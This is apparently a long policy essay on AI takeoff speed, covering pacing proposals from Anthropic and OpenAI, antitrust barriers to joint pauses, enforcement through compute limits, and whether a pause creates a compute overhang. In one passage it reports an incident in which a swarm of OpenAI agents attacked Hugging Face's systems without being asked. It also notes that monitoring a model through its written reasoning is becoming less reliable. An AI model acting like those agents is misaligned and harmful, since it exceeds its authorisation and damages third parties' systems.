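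Dafoe's account makes determinism a matter of degree and allows for the influence of law, because governments can change what competition rewards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes this view of AI. He thinks emerging technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation helps determine which direction that is. He agrees that unregulated companies racing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes, but denies that any of this is inevitable.

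### Grace's examples of restraint

Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people usually assume. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

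Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for years when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

She adds that coordination doesn't always take a treaty. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would do them no good. If AI is as dangerous to its makers as some researchers fear, good information could bring about much of the coordination. Stigma, researchers' own rules and similar laws passed separately in many countries could add to its effect. Developers could also publish less, and governments could reduce the supply of chips.

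Grace also built a spreadsheet model of a race in which each developer divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one case, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and a developer that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first. The developer still does best by working only on safety, because half of the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival, and the developer gains more from a safer rival than from an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace doubts that the model is very good and uses it only to show that the case for racing isn't obvious. The result also depends on the rival using the safety research, which it might not do if the methods are expensive or the two sides distrust each other.

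The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, objected that regulation would fail because voters and businesses like the jobs and cures that research brings. He also feared that campaigning for it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. He may have been wrong about voters. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters in November's midterm elections showed they were unhappy about AI, and that Democratic leaders, who take control of Congress in January, have joined calls for a law. But American legislation has largely stalled so far.

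A more serious difficulty is that countries lost little by holding back most of the technologies on Grace's list. A country that bans human cloning doesn't fall far behind one that allows it, and a lead in cloning doesn't help anyone clone faster. Nuclear weapons, also on the list, are a closer comparison to AI. Rival states built them as quickly as they could, and the main treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb.

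Restraint can come soon after a technology appears. In 1974, within about two years of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, leading biologists called for a pause in some work of this kind, and researchers largely observed it until they agreed on safety rules. But they were a small community with little money at stake. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked AI laboratories in 2023 to pause their largest training runs for six months, tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

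### What Anthropic has promised and what it has asked for

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do is choosing the top row of the payoff table and hoping that they don't race. If the race argument is right, such promises won't last.

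In June, in the essay that gave its internal figures on AI's help with research, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) sets out the conditions in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, another developer would take the lead without any more public deliberation, and the least cautious developers might catch up.

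In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without waiting for a full agreement. He said progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training or research.

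His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, agreeing that the field should be paced and promising to admit evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

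Evaluators make it easier to detect a broken promise, but they don't slow anything by themselves. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) notes that evaluators may publish what they find, and that Anthropic may remove sensitive material but not findings that merely make it look bad. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and writes their contract. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

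On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require outside testing and evaluators and limit both self-improvement and the general pace of progress. The government could block the release of a dangerous model and also its training or its use inside the company. He announced some steps that Anthropic was taking by itself:

| Measure | What Amodei wants for the whole field | What Anthropic has done |
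|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | A legal requirement | Committed in September, now under way |
| A wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Joint limits in democracies, then coordination with China | No fixed limit |
| More time before training | Enough to make models safe | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

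BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

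A delay can hurt a company a lot without slowing AI much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run, using the forecasting model that he and his colleagues use at the AI Futures Project, a research group. The delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the run can begin with better methods.

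The shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, Lifland expects that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from wide distributions, and those for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it covers even small improvements to a model. The simple growth equation also gives a modest effect. If software efficiency doubles every six months and λ (the exponent for duplicated effort) is 0.6, a 14-day wait leaves a company with about 5% less AI labour and makes research about 3% slower.

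### The charge of hypocrisy

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, and academics such as Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

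Other critics had already noticed that Anthropic's warnings suited its business plans. Fudan University (2026) pointed out that the June proposal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion, which led some observers to connect the two. Karpf observed that a company winning the race was asking everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

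The payoff table shows why a company that races while asking for a slowdown isn't necessarily hypocritical. It can sincerely prefer that both it and its rival slow down, and still race until they have an agreement. But a company that only wanted to look responsible could say the same thing, so outsiders learn little from such statements and more from what the company does to make an agreement easier. In Anthropic's favour, it has given evaluators access and asked for a law that would bind it, but it also adopted a far shorter wait than its chief executive recommends for everybody.

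Anthropic also affects how fast its rivals go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing towards superintelligence the company induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a leader can also push rivals towards safer practices, partly because job candidates tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could do this from second place, and Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but less strongly. Part of the pressure on rivals to race therefore comes from Anthropic's own decision to lead.

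### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to make such an agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Felstead explains that a joint pause would look a lot like that. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn output restrictions automatically. Safety might not work as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

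Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes one of the most detailed schemes for a joint pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but also little reason to expect such a pause to last. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause last, but a prosecutor would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

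Judges might treat AI differently because its risks fall mostly on people outside the industry. But a company that relied on this could face years of lawsuits and triple damages. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

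### What governments have proposed

A law could use inspections and fines to enforce limits that the companies can't enforce on themselves. The closest American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That last power would make takeoff speed an explicit matter of policy. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow 32-fold at its recent pace.

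The current administration has preferred voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves. Amodei says the accord also favours outside evaluators, which could help with checking, but its terms don't include slowing down.

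In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which concentrates on oversight. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even if the signatories had promised to slow down, several of the most capable developers could have carried on.

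The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wants nations to agree that people must always keep control. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A strict rule on human oversight could slow takeoff considerably, for example by reserving research tasks for people, but the proposal doesn't yet specify one. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so for now Britain is waiting for other countries too.

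Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but let people keep access to AI applications that are already safe. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start on communication between the two governments.

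Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

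Amodei and Lifland disagree partly because they have different estimates of how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects the research to take many years, and he thinks the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Amodei is right, a domestic law might provide enough time, just as company A's lead was long enough for one delay. If Lifland is right, the United States would lose its lead long before the research was done, and only an agreement with China would help.

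### What makes a limit enforceable

A limit works only if it covers everyone able to break it, and access to chips largely determines who that is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total computing power, and a developer can train a model across several sites.

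Limits on AI development are easier to enforce when the hardware is concentrated in a few companies and sites. So few companies make advanced chips and their memory that a handful of governments could track most of the supply. The largest sites are also hard to hide. The Colossus 2 data centre can draw an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A site with 1% of that capacity would be harder to detect because it would need only about 9 megawatts, no more than many ordinary commercial data centres.

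Small sites matter more as software improves. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then about two years and five months from now, a cluster with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could train a model as good as Colossus 2 could train today in the same amount of time. Its owner would still be behind, because the operators of Colossus 2 would have the better methods too. But a government that wanted to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system would have many more sites to watch. To keep a cap on training compute equally strict, it would have to lower the cap to about 0.4% of its original level over five years.

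The smaller cluster might catch up more slowly than this. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on training at large scale, which suggests that better methods help small clusters less. The cluster's owner also has to know the methods, and if leading laboratories stop publishing, rivals must rediscover or steal them. A thief who copied a finished model wouldn't need to train one at all, and Amodei said that protecting models from theft was one of the main reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay.

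Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. The Decoder reports that the company wants regulators to start with compute thresholds and eventually replace them with capability thresholds. But a regulator can count chips before a training run starts, whereas it can test capabilities only once at least an early version of the model exists. It would also need tests that developers couldn't easily dispute.

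A chip's use is harder to check than its location. A data centre draws power whether its chips are serving customers or running thousands of automated AI researchers, so enforcing a rule against self-improvement requires access to the company's records. Evaluators inside an American company can have that access, but few governments would give it to inspectors from a rival country.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on rules that depend on proof of safety. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, he and his colleagues accept that a rule based on actual risk would be ideal if a government applied it well. It would let companies advance whenever they had a strong case for safety, and encourage them to choose safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. But an incompetent or malicious government could judge the risk badly,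 and a cap on compute leaves officials less to decide.

Limits on research would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken a cap on training. This is one reason to include research in an agreement, as Scher and colleagues do. But inspectors would then have to monitor research that needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run, and some that needs none.

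## Whether slowing now makes a later takeoff faster

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would backfire. If developers stop large training runs while chip makers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the unused chips and methods accumulate, creating an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once, and AI capability jumps. Whether a pause is wise therefore depends partly on the technical question of how much of the lost progress comes back and how quickly.

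Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays everything afterwards by a year. He thinks the truth lies in between. Progress jumps only if the restraint ends suddenly or somebody evades it, so a stable limit produces no jump, however many chips accumulate. Some restraints, such as slowing the spread of ideas or making compute more expensive, create little overhang.

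### A one-year stop in large training runs

Suppose that each year the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, the product of the two, and the largest training run can grow as fast. Now suppose all developers stop large runs for a year, while chip makers and researchers carry on as before.

If the best model stays the same for 12 months and developers then resume at once, their first training run will have 7.5 times the effective compute of their last one. That would return them to the earlier trend, with a year of progress in a single model. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, the new model could handle tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could. Safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study.

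Governments could instead let developers resume in steps, for example by allowing the largest run to double in effective compute every three months, starting when the pause ends. That is 16-fold growth a year, so developers would still catch up with the old curve after 21 months, but no run would be more than twice as large as the one before. The rule would have to cover methods as well as chips. If it only limited chips to twice the old number, the first run would also use a year of better methods, and its effective compute would be six times that of the run before it.

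### If chip production slows too

A pause could reduce demand for chips, and researchers might find fewer improvements without large runs to learn from. The table shows how this changes the first run after a one-year stop, when developers resume at once:

| Growth during the pause | Effective compute of first run (last run = 1) | Progress that arrives at once | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 2.5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 7.5 | 12 months | none |
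| Chips 1.5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 4.5 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Chips 1.5-fold, efficiency 1.7-fold | 2.6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| No growth in either | 1 | none | 12 months |

In every row, the jump and the lasting delay add up to the length of the pause. Critics who expect a full-sized jump therefore have to accept that the pause would cause no lasting delay. To defend a full year's delay, supporters have to explain why no chips or ideas would accumulate during the pause.

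How much chip production slows probably depends on how long the pause lasts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and gives examples of very large data centres that take two to five. During a one-year pause, companies would therefore mostly receive chips and buildings they had ordered before it began. A pause of several years would give them time to cancel orders, and chip makers would then need years to recover.

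Companies also need chips to serve existing models to customers, and most of that demand would continue during a pause in training. In August 2026 OpenAI announced test results for Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which it designed for running models. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* describes the chip as part of a compute strategy that covers everything from data centres to consumer devices. Such chips may be poorly suited to training, which would make the jump smaller. But they could still run many AI researchers once someone had built a model good enough to do the research.

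### More chips when takeoff begins

Extra chips can also speed up takeoff without a sudden jump in training. Suppose human-level AI depends on a new idea, and limits on research delay that idea by a year. Chip makers keep producing chips, so when the idea comes, developers have 2.5 times as many for running AI researchers and testing their work.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier accelerating example, AI does all the research and ten doublings of efficiency take 45 months on a fixed stock of chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the same ten doublings take about 24 months. If takeoff starts a year later, when the stock is larger, they take about 17 months. The delay shortens takeoff by about seven months, but takeoff still ends about five months later. If chip production also stopped during that year, takeoff would still take about 24 months, so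 it would start and end a year later.

### OpenAI's case for starting early

OpenAI used the overhang argument to justify building powerful AI soon. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He expected short timelines, in which human-level AI arrives soon, to make coordination easier and leave "less of a compute overhang", while a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

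Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state the strongest version of this case, though neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted it. They agree that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, but argue that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies could build the best models, all Western and most openly worried about the risks. Later there might be more developers, in more countries, with more spare compute. If months during takeoff are also worth more than months before it, a leading company might do well to use up the available chips now, even though that brings human-level AI closer.

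One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The reply was that this is true, and that companies probably have more direct control over when takeoff starts than over how fast it goes. This is a serious problem for the argument for hurrying, because a company that hurries is certain to lose time before takeoff and gains time during takeoff only if a shortage of chips would have slowed it.

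In early 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own reasoning a year earlier, a larger supply of compute would make the transition more dangerous. If a company's reason to hurry is that chips are scarce, it removes that reason by making them plentiful.

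Once AI can do the research, a company can reassign chips from serving customers to research, so a stock of chips makes takeoff faster even if all of them are in use. Altman's defenders could answer that putting each new chip to work immediately prevents an overhang, because an overhang consists of unused chips. This is a fair answer about sudden jumps in training, but it doesn't account for reassigned chips.

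### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI now talks much more about slowing down. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. In November 2025, OpenAI asked in *AI progress and recommendations* whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. The same essay set a goal of building an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI believed AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

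In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. Three days later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace, and backed shared rules for when development should slow or stop. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

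None of the three essays from June and September mentions overhang. OpenAI has not publicly said whether it still believes that an early start makes takeoff slower, and it continues to expand its supply of chips. Its actions since 2023 fit Altman's preference for short timelines better than his preference for a slow takeoff.

In November, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence and suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Limiting improvement in perplexity might deal with overhang better than capping compute, because it would restrict the size of the next step whether the improvement came from chips or from methods. But prediction improves smoothly even when useful abilities appear abruptly, so a small permitted improvement in perplexity could still bring a large change in what a model can do.

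### What happened to other technologies

If pauses usually led to rapid catch-up growth, the history of technology should contain examples. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress on a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to the old trend.

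The closest case he found was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped from 1939 to 1963, first because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers broke the record repeatedly within two years. The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and another long pause followed. Optical cables and particle accelerators showed bursts of catch-up growth, but those followed technical difficulties within each field.

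Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the coalition that won the ban usually fights to keep it. Investors move their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Money can return quickly when the ban ends, but skilled people take longer to replace. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, and AI companies buy a far larger share of advanced chips than racing drivers ever bought of jet engines.

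A reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The treaties restricted warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built 27 large aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Heninger found the figures on fleet size too unreliable to use. The war also explains most of the building, since a country fighting Japan across the Pacific would have built many carriers regardless of the treaties.

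The historical record makes a full return to trend look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about AI than the number of graphs suggests. Very few of these technologies went through an external pause, and Stein-Perlman doubts that any good historical parallel exists. A commenter at AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's study, added that research on the technology itself limits progress in most technologies, whereas the limit for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

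### Why catch-up could be slower, or faster, than the chips suggest

Developers learn from each large run how to carry out the next. Stein-Perlman argues that a run ten times as large as any before it would go better if the developer had already completed an intermediate one. A pause that delays models also delays the research help those models would have given. Pachocki observes that important progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute, which suggests that fewer ideas would accumulate during a pause in large runs. However, OpenAI made the hundredfold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in roughly a year, so a large step in scale is possible.

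A limit on training compute could also lead researchers to look harder for ways to use compute efficiently. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay argued that laboratories neglect radical improvements because they can get steadier gains from more chips. If a cap led researchers to find such an improvement, and it also worked at large scale, the jump after the cap ended could be larger than if the cap had left research priorities unchanged. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, since laboratories already have strong reasons to want better algorithms, but he said he was not confident.

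### What a month is worth, and when to pause

Even a large jump may be acceptable if the pause does more good than the jump does harm. In the one-year example, people gain 12 months with today's models but lose months in which developers would have moved gradually through the skipped levels. If half the progress comes back at once, they lose six of those months, so the pause is harmful overall only if a month at the skipped levels is worth more than twice as much as a month now. If all the progress comes back at once, they lose 12, and the pause is harmful overall if a month at the skipped levels is worth any more than a month now.

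Many researchers think months close to dangerous capability are much more valuable than earlier ones, because safety researchers can test the kind of system that worries them and governments have clearer evidence to act on. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay guessed that a month during takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research as a month before it. If that is right, a jump that shortened takeoff by even five or six weeks would cancel the benefit of a year's pause beforehand.

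But catching up after an early pause doesn't necessarily mean skipping the dangerous levels. If developers catch up fully while AI is still well short of dangerous, they are back on the old curve before takeoff starts, and takeoff is no faster than it would have been without the pause. The overhang matters most when a restraint ends just before or during takeoff. This is awkward for both sides, because a pause with such complete catch-up would do little harm but would also gain no time later on.

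These considerations favour saving a pause for when models are more capable, but a late pause could also create an overhang. Today, three months of progress in chips and methods multiplies effective compute by about 1.7. Suppose AI is making algorithms improve ten times as fast, and a government stops large training runs for three months but lets automated research continue on smaller runs. Laboratories could improve their methods by as much as they would in two and a half years at today's pace, and their first large run after the pause could have about 20 times the effective compute of their last. A pause during takeoff would therefore have to cover research as well as training, as the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues does.

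A pause saved for later also has to happen when the time comes. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's promises with an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company can make such a promise without changing what it does now. Anthropic's recent decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is another reason to doubt that companies would follow through. Acting early avoids this problem and gives governments practice at checking compliance before mistakes become so harmful. But if an early pause ends without visible results, voters and companies may be less willing to accept another.

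### Which speed to prefer, and which to prepare for

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which takeoff speed would be better and what that implied for work done in advance. They favoured a slow takeoff for three reasons. Safety researchers would know much more about the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times as valuable. Public concern would spread, perhaps leading people to do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so no single system or its owner would dominate.

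Hadshar and Lintz were unsure whether having many competing systems would be good overall. It would preserve more of the existing balance of power and make a failure in any one system less disastrous, but they acknowledge that it would also give more actors powerful AI. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others.

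Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff but aim most of today's safety research at a fast one. They favor research aimed at a fast takeoff because early work makes more difference when little else will follow. Suppose researchers do 1,000 person-years of safety work before takeoff, and a slow takeoff allows another 100,000. An extra 100 person-years now would raise the total by 10% if takeoff is fast, but by only about 0.1% if it is slow. Aiming at the fast case would then make sense even if a slow takeoff were ten times as likely.

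This reasoning fails if a fast takeoff would be hopeless no matter how much work people had done beforehand. When a reader raised this objection, someone replied in the essay's comments and suggested only a modest adjustment, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

The same assumption can mislead people who are choosing a strategy, because someone who takes a fast takeoff as given will ignore the chance to prevent it. The essay's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Safety researchers had opposed it because it would be hard to understand. But that may also make it hard for AI to improve the system, which could slow takeoff, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought neuromorphic AI might be the better choice. They also worried that warnings about recursive self-improvement could encourage people to attempt it.

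Part of their argument is out of date. Safety researchers in 2014 had to guess what advanced AI would look like, whereas they can now experiment on language models that may closely resemble its early forms. This makes work before takeoff more useful and weakens the case for saving time for later. But Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's main safety methods, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable as models improve. So researchers may still have to do some of the most important work on systems that don't exist yet.

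### What would decide the question

Whether a particular pause would lead to a faster takeoff depends on several quantities, and researchers know some of them much better than others:

| Quantity | How well people know it |
|---|---|
| Growth of the chip stock | Well measured at present, but its response to a pause is a guess |
| Share of better methods that researchers could find without large runs | Poorly known, and no experiment has measured it directly |
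| Speed at which developers could scale up after a pause | Partly known from earlier large increases, but not from a long halt |
| Distance from current models to dangerous ones | Very uncertain, and disputed among researchers |
| Value of a month near danger compared with a month now | A matter of judgement, with informal guesses as high as ten to one |
| How suddenly the restraint would end | Unknown in advance, but lawmakers can influence it |

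Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with different compute budgets, which could narrow the estimate for methods. If teams limited to small runs found most of the improvements that teams with more compute found, governments should expect a large overhang from any pause that allows research to continue. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of a jump before the results are in by writing a gradual return to large runs into the original rule. But they can't guarantee that a later government will keep to it, especially if a rival breaks the pause and that government lifts it in response.

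## How forecasts mix technical facts with guesses about decisions

Takeoff forecasters have to decide how to treat possible pauses, new laws and budget cuts. They can leave these out and estimate how fast AI would advance if nobody held back, which is close to full-effort speed. Or they can include guesses about what companies and governments will do, and estimate actual speed. Readers often can't tell which of the two a published forecast gives.

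Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 33% chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, and a 5% chance if somebody does. If this person also thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall forecast is

(0.6 × 33%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 22%

A second forecaster gives superintelligence only a 23% chance without a slowdown, but thinks a slowdown is just 5% likely, which also works out to 22%. The two forecasters would report the same number while disagreeing about both the technology and the politics.

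### Davidson's model of 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later worked on the estimates of the returns ratio r, wrote a draft report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In his model, AI becomes more capable as the effective compute of the largest training run grows. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them as well as a professional.

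His best guess was that the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and thought it might grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase would take about 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

These growth rates depend partly on spending. Davidson expected companies to spend much more as AI improved, because AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while the world was spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research. This is a sensible guess about what investors will decide.

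He gave takeoff a 25% chance of lasting less than a year and a 50% chance of lasting less than three, if human-level AI arrived by 2100. One of his reasons for expecting a longer takeoff was that people might become worried and deliberately slow down, so these figures already allow for that choice. He also estimated that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year if people did not choose to go slower. Adding the two durations would therefore combine estimates that make different assumptions about whether people slow down.

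### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. They first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful one "starting from roughly the same premises". The story is the same until a decision in October 2027 about whether to slow down, so the endings differ mainly because of that decision. Although the stated goal was predictive accuracy, having two endings doesn't show how likely each one is.

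The scenario rests on a more technical forecast, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when the leading company will have an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The scenario describes what happens next using an "R&D progress multiplier", the number of months of ordinary progress made in one month with AI's help. In Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with two of the scenario's authors, Scott Alexander recalled a multiplier of about five for algorithms by around March 2027. A multiplier depends less on spending decisions than a date does, because a bigger budget would speed up research both with and without AI.

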